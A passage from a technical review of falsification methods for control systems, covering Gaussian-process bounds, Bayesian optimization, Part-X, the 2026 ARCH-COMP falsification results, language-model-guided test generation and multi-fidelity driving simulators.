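√β = Σ*B*ᵢ + 4σ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + Σ*I*ᵢ),

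where *I*ᵢ measures how much the runs have revealed about part *i*, and *B*ᵢ is a limit on how complicated that part's margin can be as a function of the input. The tester has to supply *B*ᵢ. For a black box nobody knows it, and if the guess is too low, the certificate may be false.

Many controllers have several requirements, and one run can test them all. For example, a single gearbox drive records speed, engine speed and gear, and a monitor can score every rule from that record. ConBO-LS, a method in the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox, takes advantage of this by joining all of a model's requirements with "and", using the statistical dependence between them, and concentrating on the subset that looks most likely to fail. When one requirement fails, the method continues testing the rest.

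In the competition, ConBO-LS had 1,500 runs for each model, whereas other tools could use 1,500 for each requirement. It began with 100 sampled inputs and chose the rest one at a time. In the version of the gearbox benchmark that fixes the format of the inputs, it found violations of seven of the ten requirements in all ten searches, and of the other three in five, six and nine searches. AT1, the 120 speed limit, was the hardest to violate.

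### When the input has many dimensions

A Gaussian process predicts a run's result from nearby runs, and with many inputs few runs are nearby. If each input's range spans three length scales, ten inputs divide the search space into 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, cells one length scale wide. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for the confidence-bound method at roughly ten dimensions. The gearbox drive from the previous section already reaches that limit, and a benchmark with five cars following one another needs 40 numbers for its throttle and brake.

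*Random embeddings* use a random matrix to reduce the number of dimensions searched. To search 40 inputs using five numbers, the tester draws a random matrix **A** with 40 rows and five columns. The search chooses only a list **z** of five numbers, and the system runs on the 40 numbers **Az**. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues applied this to falsification in 2017, and Ramezani and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search algorithm.

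Ramezani and colleagues object to the approach for two reasons. First, many of the inputs it generates fall outside the allowed range, so the program moves them to the nearest limit and the search spends too many runs at the edges. Second, nobody knows in advance how many dimensions to keep. Deshmukh's team used different embeddings for different examples, but trying several is impractical when each test is expensive. The first problem can sometimes help, since extreme inputs often break specifications, as Ramezani (2022) observes in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The full-throttle counterexample to AT1 is one such input.

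TuRBO keeps all the dimensions but models only a small part of the space at a time. It draws a box, the *trust region*, around the best input so far and fits a Gaussian process inside it. The box grows when tests improve on the best input and shrinks when they don't. Its usual acquisition rule is *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random function from the model and tests the input where that function is lowest. Ramezani and colleagues also gave it a lower confidence bound and a version of probability of improvement that favors failures.

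A small box helps with sudden jumps because the function may be smooth on each side of the jump. It should help less on a plateau. If every run in the box returns the same value, as in a gearbox drive that never approaches fourth gear, shrinking the box provides no new information.

πBO instead uses what an engineer already suspects. The engineer specifies a probability distribution over the inputs, with more weight where a failure seems likely, and the method multiplies the acquisition score by it. The influence of this prior fades as runs accumulate, so a wrong guess delays the search without blocking it permanently. The hand-written scores in the ATheNA tool have no such safeguard, because their weight stays fixed throughout the search.

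Ramezani and colleagues evaluated both methods on standard falsification benchmarks. Trust regions outperformed traditional optimization methods on problems that were hard to falsify. Expert priors helped most when the budget was small. The choice of acquisition function noticeably changed the number of runs on only some problems.

Bayesian optimization can work beyond the ten-dimension limit. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to stop before an obstacle 5 meters ahead. The search controlled 100 successive sensor readings of the obstacle's position, each between 4.5 and 5.5. Within 250 runs, searches that modeled all 100 inputs found more counterexamples on average than searches that compressed them, and random sampling found the fewest. This may be because the controller was linear, so each reading moves the car forward or back by a nearly fixed amount and the function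 is simple to learn. A system whose inputs interact strongly would be much harder to model.

### Bounding the share of inputs that fail

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) try to work out what we can conclude when a directed search finds no violations. Their algorithm divides the search space into regions that pass, regions that fail and regions it can't yet classify, then estimates the share of the space that fails.

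The algorithm starts with the whole space as one region. In each undecided region, it makes a set number of spread-out runs, fits a Gaussian process to that region alone, and adds runs chosen by expected improvement. It then evaluates the model at thousands of points, which requires no further runs. The region passes if the pessimistic prediction is above zero everywhere and fails if the optimistic prediction is below zero everywhere. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the region in two and repeats these steps on each half. It still makes some runs in regions that have passed or failed, and withdraws the verdict if new results contradict it. Because each region has its own model, a jump in one part of the space doesn't distort predictions in another.

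Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 equipped with a system that steers the aircraft away from the ground. The search varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the altitude had to stay above zero for 15 seconds. They repeated the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 runs per search.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Searches that found a crash | Estimated failing share, per million (95% interval) | Lowest robustness value found (feet) |
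|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 687 (671 to 702) | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 4.9 (0 to 12.0) | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 (0 to 9.3) | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 (0 to 8.8) | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 (0 to 0.05) | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

At 2,338 feet, uniform random sampling gave an estimated failure rate of 2.3 per million runs. At that rate, a random search would need about 430,000 runs to find one crash. Part-X's own estimate of the failure rate implies about 200,000. Part-X had 35 successful searches, or one for every 7,100 runs or fewer, which made it roughly 30 to 60 times as efficient as random search.

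The results near the threshold also make sense. Between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet, the lowest value found rises by a tenth of a foot, the same amount as the starting altitude. The aircraft is therefore probably safe from about 2,338.44 feet upward. At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X still allows for about three failing inputs per million. This is probably a false alarm, but a reasonable one, because the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch.

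This was a favorable case, with three inputs, a deterministic simulator and 5,000 runs per search. The 2026 competition gave Part-X 2,000 runs per search and systems with more inputs. Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's 95% bounds but do not analyze them in depth. The bounds can be roughly checked because they also report how many uniformly random runs it took to break each requirement. The last column below is calculated from those counts for the version of the benchmark with a fixed input format, assuming that the random runs and Part-X drew on the same search space.

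| Requirement | Part-X searches that found a failure | Part-X bounds on failing share | Share implied by random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.06% | at most 0.02% |
| AT51: stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 | 22% to 59% | about 5% |
| AT52: the same for second gear | 10 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
| CCx: gaps between five cars stay above 7.5 | 10 | 0 to 0 | about 0.07% |
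| CC4: the last gap regularly recovers to 8 or more | 0 | 0 to 0 | at most 0.02% |
| SC: condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.003% | at most 0.02% |

Part-X did well as a search method. It took about 31 runs on average to find a violation of AT1, while ConBO-LS took about 1,130 in the half of its searches that succeeded. However, ConBO-LS used those runs to search for violations of ten requirements at once.

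The bounds are much less convincing. For AT52, Part-X found a counterexample in every search, after 67 runs on average, yet its lower and upper bounds on the failing share were both zero. Random sampling found ten violations of the same rule in about 740 runs, which puts the share between roughly 0.6% and 2.3%. For AT51, the bounds are several times too high.

CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, broke CC4 in eight of ten searches, so the zeros for CC4 do not mean that it has no violations. They would be the easiest zeros to misread, because none of the runs behind them found a failure. Part-X's failure to break the competition's F-16 benchmark is harder to explain, since the benchmark has only three inputs and four other methods broke it in all ten of their searches.

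The zeros probably come partly from how the intervals are built. In the original F-16 study, the intervals describe how much the estimate varied over the 50 repeats. If the competition's intervals work the same way, ten searches that all estimate zero produce an interval from zero to zero, however wrong the model is. The rule of three always gives an upper bound above zero, and that bound is still 0.015% after 20,000 random runs without a violation, as many runs as Part-X's ten searches could make together.

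Pedrielli and colleagues prove a bound on the classification error, but its conditions are demanding. Robustness must be smooth within each of a set of regions, the kernel's parameters must be known, and the initial runs must produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check of its predictions against runs held out from the fitting. In practice, the program estimates the kernel's parameters from the same runs. The scores of yes/no rules such as AT52 jump rather than change smoothly, and a smooth model can average over a thin failing region and miss it.

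Even when the conditions hold, the proof needs many runs. It allows each region an error probability of up to

(ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of runs in the region, α is the chosen significance level and *p* is a probability taken from the region's model. With 40 runs and α = 0.05, this is at least 28%. Ten such regions are then all correct with a guaranteed probability of only 3.5%, which is no assurance at all. With 1,000 runs per region, the error could fall to about 2%.

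The number of inputs also affects how to interpret the failing share. If a failure requires each of 40 numbers to be in the upper half of its range, the failing share is about one in a trillion, but a search that follows the robustness value might find the failure quickly. A real user might also find it quickly if real inputs tend to be high together. The bound applies to inputs drawn uniformly from the search space, and inputs in real use are rarely distributed that way.

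Part-X also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. The basic Gaussian process allows for noise through σ², but it predicts the average result at each input and normally assumes equal scatter everywhere. Suppose that repeated runs of one input have an average robustness of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1. The model will learn the average and the search will move elsewhere, although about one run in 18 at that input breaks the rule. The tester would have to run that input 54 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

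## The yearly competition between falsification tools

Each experiment so far used its own problems and budget, so their results are hard to compare. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify and test control systems, has a falsification category in which every tool works on the same requirements. Khandait and colleagues report the 2026 results for eight tools.

### The rules

The 2026 benchmark has 29 requirements for 12 simulated models. Ten concern the gearbox and six concern five cars following one another. The others cover an engine's fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, an F-16, a steam condenser, a pacemaker, and five small neural networks built only to be hard to falsify. Developers run their own tools on their own machines, with ten trials per requirement and normally at most 1,500 runs per trial. Uniform random search is the baseline.

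Developers decide how to describe an input that varies over time in the free format, while the organizers decide in the constrained format. Under the constrained format, the gearbox's throttle and brake stay constant between jumps and can jump at most once every five seconds.

The tester's choice of input format can make the search much easier or harder. In the free format, random search found a violation of AT51, the first-gear rule, in only one of ten trials, or about once in 14,400 runs. In the constrained format, it succeeded in every trial, after about 20 runs on average. Sudden jumps in the throttle probably force quick gear changes that smoother inputs rarely cause.

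Developers submit inputs they believe break each rule, and Tanmay Khandait checks them independently. The check tests whether the input is within its allowed range, whether the run breaks the rule, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. It has caught real discrepancies. For example, it rejected some counterexamples from FalCAuN, a tool that samples the outputs at intervals and so ignores some of what happens between samples. Other rejections were false alarms. The fuel controller's throttle has to stay below 61.2 degrees, and some valid inputs were rounded up to that limit in the exported file. The checking program does not yet support the F-16 or the five synthetic networks.

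### Where guidance helped

The table shows selected results in the constrained format. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, then the average number of runs in those trials. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, ForeSee scores one part of a rule at a time, and GLLMPro, new in 2026, uses a language model.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
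| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10: 31 | 8: 473 | 10: 1 |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10: 19 | 10: 21 | 7: 52 | 10: 1 |
| AT54: stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10: 48 | 10: 23 | 10: 40 | 10: 161 |
| AT6a: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 35 for the first 4 | 10: 157 | 10: 34 | 10: 108 | 10: 31 |
| CC2: the last gap between cars regularly reaches 15 | 10: 12 | 10: 4 | 0 | 10: 1.1 |
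| CC5: if the first gap stays wide, the last gap soon does too | 10: 37 | 10: 4.5 | 10: 52 | 7: 251 |
| PM: the pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6: 576 | no result | 0 | 10: 4.8 |

Guidance made the largest difference on AT1. Random search found no violation in 15,000 runs, so by the rule of three it would need at least 5,000 runs on average to find one. CRLFal needed 31, which makes it at least 160 times as efficient.

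On AT2, random search had a lower average number of runs than five of the seven tools with results. The number of runs random search needs has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten trials is uncertain by roughly a third. Some of the gaps, such as the one between random search's 19 runs and CRLFal's 21, are therefore too small to separate the tools. But ForeSee failed in three of its ten trials on this easy rule, which is unlikely to be bad luck.

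ForeSee did even worse on CC2, making 15,000 runs without breaking a rule that random search breaks in about 12. That can only happen if the search keeps testing the wrong part of the search space. This is a good reason to begin any guided search with a few dozen random runs, even when each run is expensive. Bayesian optimization usually does this already.

Random search broke 15 requirements in all ten trials, so about half of the benchmark is a poor test of how well a tool finds rare failures. No tool broke the steam-condenser requirement in 2026, but it can be broken. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten successes in ten trials for FReaK, which was not entered in 2026. FReaK needed 45 runs on average in the free format. It fits a linear model to the system's behavior, calculates which outputs that model can reach, and tests the input with the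 lowest predicted robustness.

### Why there is no winner

The organizers decline to name a winner because "no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others". Many tools skipped some requirements. Some tools also need their settings tuned for each experiment, which takes runs or working hours that are not included in the tables. FlexiFal's developers, for example, chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error.

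The published averages also have a flaw that a reader could easily miss, because they leave out the trials that failed. ATheNA, the tool with hand-written scores, averaged 47 runs on the car-spacing rule CCx, and ForeSee averaged 102. But ATheNA succeeded in only three trials, whereas ForeSee succeeded in all ten. A fairer measure divides all the runs by the number of successes:

cost per counterexample = (runs in successful trials + cap × failed trials) / successful trials.

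For ATheNA this is (3 × 47 + 1,500 × 7) / 3, or about 3,550 runs, the most of the three tools even though its average was the lowest. For random search, which broke the rule in six trials after about 400 runs each, it is about 1,400. For ForeSee it is still 102.

The tables don't follow their own convention consistently either. On CC4, ConBO-LS, the Bayesian method that tests many requirements at once, has one success, a mean of 1,387.3 runs and a median of 1,500. With only one success, the mean and median should be equal. One success after 373 runs and nine failures counted as 1,500 each would give exactly these numbers. On AT1, the method has five successes and a mean of 1,131.7, which cannot be the average of five whole numbers. If failures were counted as 1,500 there too, the five successful trials took about 763 runs on average.

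### Language models as the searcher

GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose the tests. The prompt contains the rule, a description of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier runs. GPT-5 returns up to eight inputs with a short reason for each. GLLMPro discards any that are malformed, out of range or repeated, and runs the others.

GLLMPro broke AT1 and AT2 on the first run in all ten trials. Its pacemaker result is perhaps more impressive, because that rule was hard for most other methods to break. The only input is the pacemaker's lower rate limit, and ATheNA's handwritten score pushes this limit down. GLLMPro needed fewer than five runs on average, and ATheNA needed 130.

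GLLMPro did worse than random search on other rules. On AT54 it averaged 161 runs, compared with 48 for random search, although with ten trials each, chance may explain part of that gap. The difference is clearer on CC5, where GLLMPro failed in three trials and random search never failed.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and describe it in more detail. The model proposes one input at a time, with no random runs beforehand. The prompt contains the name of each input ("throttle level at 0 seconds") and its range, the rule in signal temporal logic, and the ten most recent runs. Each run includes the input, the robustness value, samples of the output over time, and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness value. After the near miss on AT1, for example, the prompt links the value of 0.419 to a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

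The program finds the critical time by retracing the robustness calculation from the outside in. At each minimum or maximum, it follows the part of the rule or the moment that supplied the value, and if that part has its own time window, it continues into that window. One of the paper's examples uses the rule "at every moment in the first 10 seconds, *x* must be at least 0 at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later". The outer part of the rule is lowest at 2 seconds, but that value comes from *x* at 3 seconds. Lowering *x* at 3 seconds reduces the robustness value from 0.6 to 0.54. A search directed to 2 seconds would try to change the wrong part of the run.

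Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, with the tools from the 2025 competition on 21 requirements in the free format. They ranked the tools by number of successes, then by average number of runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties, although they capped its trials at 100 runs to save money. It found violations of six requirements on the first run in every trial.

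LLM-Falsifier's lead over random search was often huge, but its lead over the best numerical tool was usually small. For example, the requirement AT6b limits the speed to 50 for eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. LLM-Falsifier broke it after 4.7 runs on average, FReaK after 6.2 and random search after 251. FReaK was more reliable, breaking all 21 requirements in every trial. LLM-Falsifier never broke four of them, and it broke the magnet controller's main requirement in only one of ten trials. Random search broke that requirement in every trial, after 39 runs on average. The low cap may explain some of LLM-Falsifier's failures, but not the ones on the magnet controller.

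Asking a language model also takes time. With gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort, each step on the gearbox took about 82 seconds. For AT6b, the search would be faster than random sampling only if a run took longer than about 1.6 seconds. Systems whose runs take minutes easily meet that condition, but the gearbox runs fast enough that random sampling might well finish first.

### Understanding, memory or an easy guess

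Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added information to the prompt one piece at a time to find out which pieces helped. They used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with the same 100-run cap. The cells again show successes out of ten and the average number of runs.

| Requirement | Scores only | Plus names and rule | Plus outputs | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9: 25.2 | 10: 1.4 | 10: 1.4 | 10: 1.2 |
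| AT6b | 5: 60.2 | 9: 50.7 | 10: 14.2 | 10: 9.3 |
| CC3 | 10: 14.7 | 10: 1.0 | 10: 1.0 | 10: 1.0 |
| CC5 | 10: 12.0 | 5: 59.0 | 4: 49.5 | 7: 29.0 |
| NNx | 10: 1.0 | 10: 1.0 | 10: 1.0 | 10: 1.0 |

Names and the rule account for nearly all of the improvement on AT1, probably because the model has learned from ordinary text that more throttle makes a car go faster. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that also broke AT1 at once, fits this explanation: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of the model used for the main results, so this is only indirect evidence about that model.

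Another possibility is that the models have memorized the benchmark. The gearbox requirements have been public for about a decade, and the competition reports describe in words the throttle and brake settings that ATheNA targets. Adding the names "throttle" and "brake" would help a model whether it was recalling a published answer or reasoning about a car, so the improvement on AT1 fits both explanations. The improvement would carry over to a tester's private system only if it came from general knowledge.

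Models do recognize benchmarks. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) found that their language-model searches could find the best point of one standard mathematical test function on the first try. They then disguised the test functions by renaming the inputs and moving the best points. Claude, working without an optimization program, still recognized some of the functions from the pattern of results and exploited what it knew. GLLMPro's prompts kept the benchmark's original signal names, and LLM-Falsifier took its names from the model files, so neither had even the protection of disguised names.

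Some first-run successes need neither understanding nor memory. On NNx, another requirement for the magnet controller, gpt-5-nano succeeded on its first run even when the prompt contained no names, no rule and no earlier runs. Its default first guess must have been a counterexample. Numerical tools can be lucky in the same way. ForeSee falsified one of the fuel-control requirements on its first run in all ten trials, and FReaK did the same with the F-16, although Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call a first-run success "essentially impossible" for a purely numerical optimizer.

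Many counterexamples in this benchmark lie at extreme settings, which uniform sampling almost never draws. Of the ten control points in a free-format AT1 input, only the first four for the throttle and the first two for the brake affect the first 20 seconds. If a tester randomly sets each point to its minimum or maximum, there is a 1 in 64 chance that those four throttle points are all at 100 and both brake points are at 0, which breaks the rule. This crude method would need 64 runs on average, while uniform sampling found nothing in 15,000. The language models' apparent advantage on AT1 therefore comes partly from a weak baseline, although finding a counterexample in one run is still much better than needing 64.

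To distinguish knowledge of cars from memory of the answer, a tester could reverse the throttle, so that 0 means fully open, and tell the model about the change. Knowledge of cars would still help, but the remembered answer would be wrong. The synthetic networks offer another check, since their outputs have names like *b* and no real-world meaning. LLM-Falsifier's experiments did not include these networks.

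### Whether the models learn from results

A good first guess is useful, but a search must also improve when the guess fails. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models improve in this way. They asked the models to choose, from more than 18,000 candidates, genes whose removal would strongly affect a cell. The models chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results after every round. In the control condition, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, which made the feedback useless.

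Shuffling the feedback made almost no difference. On one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59.4 strong genes on average with true feedback and 57.6 with shuffled feedback. Random choice would have found about 23. The model's choices clearly reflected some knowledge of genes, but the experimental results didn't improve them. The model may still have changed its choices in response to the results.

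Those models date from 2024, and LLM-Falsifier provides more recent evidence to the contrary. On AT6b, adding the outputs of earlier runs to the prompt cut the average number of runs from 50.7 to 14.2 and raised the number of successes from nine to ten. There are no outputs to include before the first run, so gpt-5-nano must have been learning from results. Shuffling the history would test this more directly, but the ablations did not include that. On CC5, adding the outputs did not help, and the prompt with scores alone worked best.

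*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies disagree about whether language models adapt reliably to feedback, and its system does not depend on them doing so. A language model chooses genes for the first three of ten rounds, then hands over to a smaller network trained on 1,349 past experiments to use feedback. On 20 later experiments, the combination found 5.67 times as many strong genes as random selection, and did better than either language models or the trained network alone. In one example, the network's fourth-round choices included 11 strong genes when it had the earlier results and 7 when the researchers withheld them. A falsification tool could use a similar handover, but training the second network would require records from many earlier searches.

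Language models can also misinterpret the feedback they do use. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B had 30 tests per problem. When a single prompt had to choose both a strategy and the next input, the search was unstable and often settled too early. The search was steadier when one prompt set the balance between exploration and exploitation and another picked the input. However, on a smooth test function with a long, narrow valley, the model mistook slow progress for being stuck and moved away, while standard acquisition functions converged smoothly.

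### Putting a Gaussian process under the model's direction

Language models are best at the start of a search, when a Gaussian process has no data, but Gaussian processes are better later, when the search requires precise numerical comparisons. Brunzema and colleagues combine them in a system that pairs a language-model agent, Sara, with an optimization program, lenz.

Sara reads a description of the problem and decides which test to run. Before each test, she can ask lenz for predictions, for a measure of how well the Gaussian process fits the data, or for suggested inputs. She can accept a suggestion, change it or ignore it. She can also narrow the search region or switch to another acquisition function. Consulting lenz uses computing time but none of the test budget.

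The experiments compared Sara with Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization program, and LLAMBO, in which a language model proposes inputs without a Gaussian process. The table gives the median gap between the best result found and the true optimum, so lower is better. Sara and LLAMBO both used Claude Opus 4.8 and received a description of the chemistry problems but not the mathematical ones.

| Problem | Spread-out sampling | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara |
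|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley function, 10 inputs | 19.3 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 4.0 |
| Hartmann function with a constraint, 6 inputs | 2.28 | 0.01 | 3.02 | 0.004 |
| Simulated Heck reaction, 6 inputs | 64.3 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, 6 inputs | 80.7 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 |

Without a description, the agent did about as well as Ax, and the language model on its own was sometimes worse than spread-out sampling. On the reactions, LLAMBO and Sara both started well, but LLAMBO stopped improving far from the optimum, while Sara kept improving with the Gaussian process's help. The researchers designed their own reaction functions to resemble textbook chemistry, which favors a model that has already learned that chemistry.

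They also took away the agent's access to the Gaussian process, and the full system was clearly better on random functions with 12 and 16 inputs, which no model could have memorized. But giving the agent control also caused problems. Early versions of Sara sometimes accepted every suggestion from lenz, which reduced the system to ordinary Bayesian optimization. Stronger instructions lessened this problem but did not eliminate it. Sara also tended to keep habits formed early in a search.

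Other hybrids limit the damage a bad suggestion can do. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes LGBO, in which the language model suggests a promising region in every round and the Gaussian process shifts its predictions accordingly. Its developers proved a bound on how much bad suggestions from the language model can reduce performance. Gupta and colleagues use the language model only to suggest five starting candidates per round, then fill the rest of the batch with the candidates most similar to those five.

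None of these hybrids has been tried on the competition's requirements, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest combining language-model exploration with numerical refinement as future work. The magnet controller would be a natural place to start, because LLM-Falsifier failed to falsify its main requirement in nine of ten trials, while ConBO-LS falsified it every time in both input formats, after 76 runs on average in the constrained one.

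## Driving simulators of different cost and accuracy

Every search described so far runs all its tests on one system, but developers of self-driving software can usually choose between simulators. A detailed simulator such as CARLA generates lidar readings for the software to interpret and models the car's motion with rigid-body physics. A simple one gives the software each obstacle's exact position and calculates the car's motion with a short formula. In the pairs that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested in *SimFusion* (2026), the simple simulator was 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed one.

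The *fidelity* of a simplified test is how closely its result matches that of the full test. A *multi-fidelity* search runs simplified tests, which take less time or computation, to find out where full tests are worth running.

### A model of two simulators

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, extended the Gaussian process to cover several simulators at once. Their model links the robustness values that two simulators give for the same input *x*:

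high(*x*) = η · low(*x*) + gap(*x*).

Here η is a constant that the program estimates from the runs. The gap is a correction with its own Gaussian process, so it can vary across the search space. If the less accurate simulator scores 0.3 too high on crowded roads, the predicted gap there should settle near −0.3. The program can learn this only by comparing the two simulators on similar inputs. Shahrooei and colleagues (2024) therefore begin with a set of inputs for the less accurate simulator and repeat some of them on the more accurate one.

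Let *v* be the prior variance of low(*x*) and *g* the variance of the gap. The high-fidelity result then has variance η²*v* + *g*. A noise-free low-fidelity run at *x* removes the first term, but more low-fidelity runs cannot reduce the variance below *g*.

Suppose that η = 1 and a run in the less accurate simulator returns a robustness value of 0.6. If the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that the more accurate simulator would show a violation is 12%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 38%, not much below the 50% chance before any run.

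### Information per unit of cost

The acquisition function has to choose a simulator as well as an input. Shahrooei and colleagues use entropy search, aimed at the expensive simulator's lowest robustness value, and divide the expected information by the cost λ of a run on each simulator *i*:

score(*x*, *i*) = expected information from running *x* on simulator *i* / λᵢ.

The program makes the run with the highest score. In the 2024 study's highway simulation, a full run costs 14.5 times as much as a cheap one. Suppose a full run would yield 0.9 bits of information, where one bit halves the number of equally likely locations for the minimum. Its score is 0.9/14.5, or about 0.06 bits per unit of cost. A cheap run has a cost of 1, so if it would yield 0.2 bits, it scores 0.2 and the program chooses it.

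Each additional run of the low-fidelity simulator provides less information about that simulator, and the uncertainty about how its results differ from the full simulator's remains. Once the best low-fidelity run would provide less than 0.06 bits of information, the program switches to the full simulator.

The rule favors tests that provide more information, whether or not they confirm a failure. A violation found on the less accurate simulator is only a candidate until the tester reproduces it on the more accurate one.

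### Small savings on three toy problems

The 2022 study tested controllers on three standard reinforcement learning exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft near a target without tilting or spinning too much. The searches varied seven, five and four numbers respectively, such as the starting position and the mass of the pole, and each search used 25 to 35 runs.

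The researchers made each low-fidelity simulator by adding noise to the full simulator's sensor readings or by rounding its measurements to two decimal places. The table compares their method with ordinary Bayesian optimization on the full simulator and with random search.

| | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs avoided, noisy version | up to 20% | 24% | 23% |
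| Full runs avoided, rounded version | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Lowest value, noisy version | −0.1023 | −0.0535 | −0.362 |
| Lowest value, rounded version | −0.1023 | −0.0535 | −0.492 |
| Lowest value, full simulator only | −0.0994 | −0.0514 | −0.551 |
| Lowest value, random search | −0.0980 | −0.0418 | −0.291 |

The study assumed that a run in the full simulator takes five times as much computing time as a run in a degraded one. Under that assumption, moving 20% of the runs to a degraded simulator saves a modest 16% of the total computing time. Neither degraded version would have saved time in practice, because adding noise to a simulator doesn't make it faster.

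On the cart-pole, random search came within about 4% of the lowest value that any method found, probably because failures were common. The study reports that 20 evaluations were enough to find 20 counterexamples there. The search could shift the cart's position by up to 2 in either direction, while the rule required the cart to stay within 1 of the center. Taken at face value, those ranges mean that half of all random inputs break the rule before the controller acts.

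### Larger savings, and what they measure

The 2024 study kept the cart-pole and lander tasks and added highway, merge and roundabout driving tasks. It also tested adding a third simulator of intermediate fidelity. Each search used 200 runs, and the researchers checked violations found in the lower-fidelity simulators on the full-fidelity one.

The next table shows how much the method reduced the cost per real counterexample, compared with Bayesian optimization on the full simulator alone. The average cost of a run is calculated from the published cost ratios and each simulator's share of the runs.

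| Task | Full run costs, in cheap runs | Share of runs on the full simulator (two simulators) | Average cost of a run, as a share of a full run (two simulators) | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20.8 | 23% | 27% | 32% | 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Highway | 14.5 | 11% | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| Merge | 2.6 | 8% | 44% | 58% | 3% |
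| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 16% | 70% | 61% |

The paper's text gives the two merge savings in the opposite order, but this must be a mistake. With three simulators, the merge search did half its runs on the full simulator and another 31% on one that cost nearly as much, so it could hardly have saved 58%.

In the highway task, inaccuracy offset much of the saving from using a lower-cost simulator. The average run cost only 17% as much as a run on the full simulator, but the cost per real counterexample fell by only 26%. If the published costs leave out the checking runs, the two-simulator search found real counterexamples less than a quarter as often per run as the search on the full simulator alone. In every task except the lander, the full-simulator search found more real counterexamples in its 200 runs than the two-simulator search did.

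Mixing simulators raised the share of candidates that proved real, compared with using a cheaper simulator alone. The share was about 26% higher on the cart-pole, 30% higher on the lander and 12% higher on the highway, with larger gains on the other two tasks. The method also had a lower cost per counterexample than TuRBO and πBO, the two refinements of Bayesian optimization described earlier, except on the highway, where TuRBO beat the three-simulator version. The study did not compare these methods with random search, so we can't tell whether any of them was necessary.

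Its cost ratios are also hard to interpret. Shahrooei and colleagues timed the simulators, then multiplied the ratio of running times by the similarity of the trajectories:

cost ratio = (time of a full run / time of a cheap run) × cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity is at most 1, so an inaccurate simulator is assigned a higher cost than its running time would suggest. But the gap in the model already accounts for inaccuracy, so the selection rule penalizes inaccuracy twice. Because the costs are not measured in hours, a 70% reduction in cost doesn't mean the search finished in 30% of the time.

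The sizes of the ratios are puzzling too. The full highway simulator updates 15 times a second instead of 11 and has 25 cars instead of 23, so it should take about 1.5 times as long to run. Runs of the faster simulator that ended early in a crash might explain some of the remaining difference. The ratio matters because it can reverse the program's choice. At 1.5 to 1, the full run worth 0.9 bits would score 0.6 and beat the faster run worth 0.2.

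The faster version of the roundabout simulation differs only in that the other drivers are more polite, brake less sharply and wait slightly longer before changing lanes. These changes make the test easier rather than the simulation coarser, and they don't explain why it would run 27 times as fast.

### Changing the frame rate

*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural difference in fidelity, the number of times per second that the simulator updates its world. In the simulator they used, MetaDrive, running time is proportional to the frame rate, so a run at 60 frames per second takes six times as long as one at 10.

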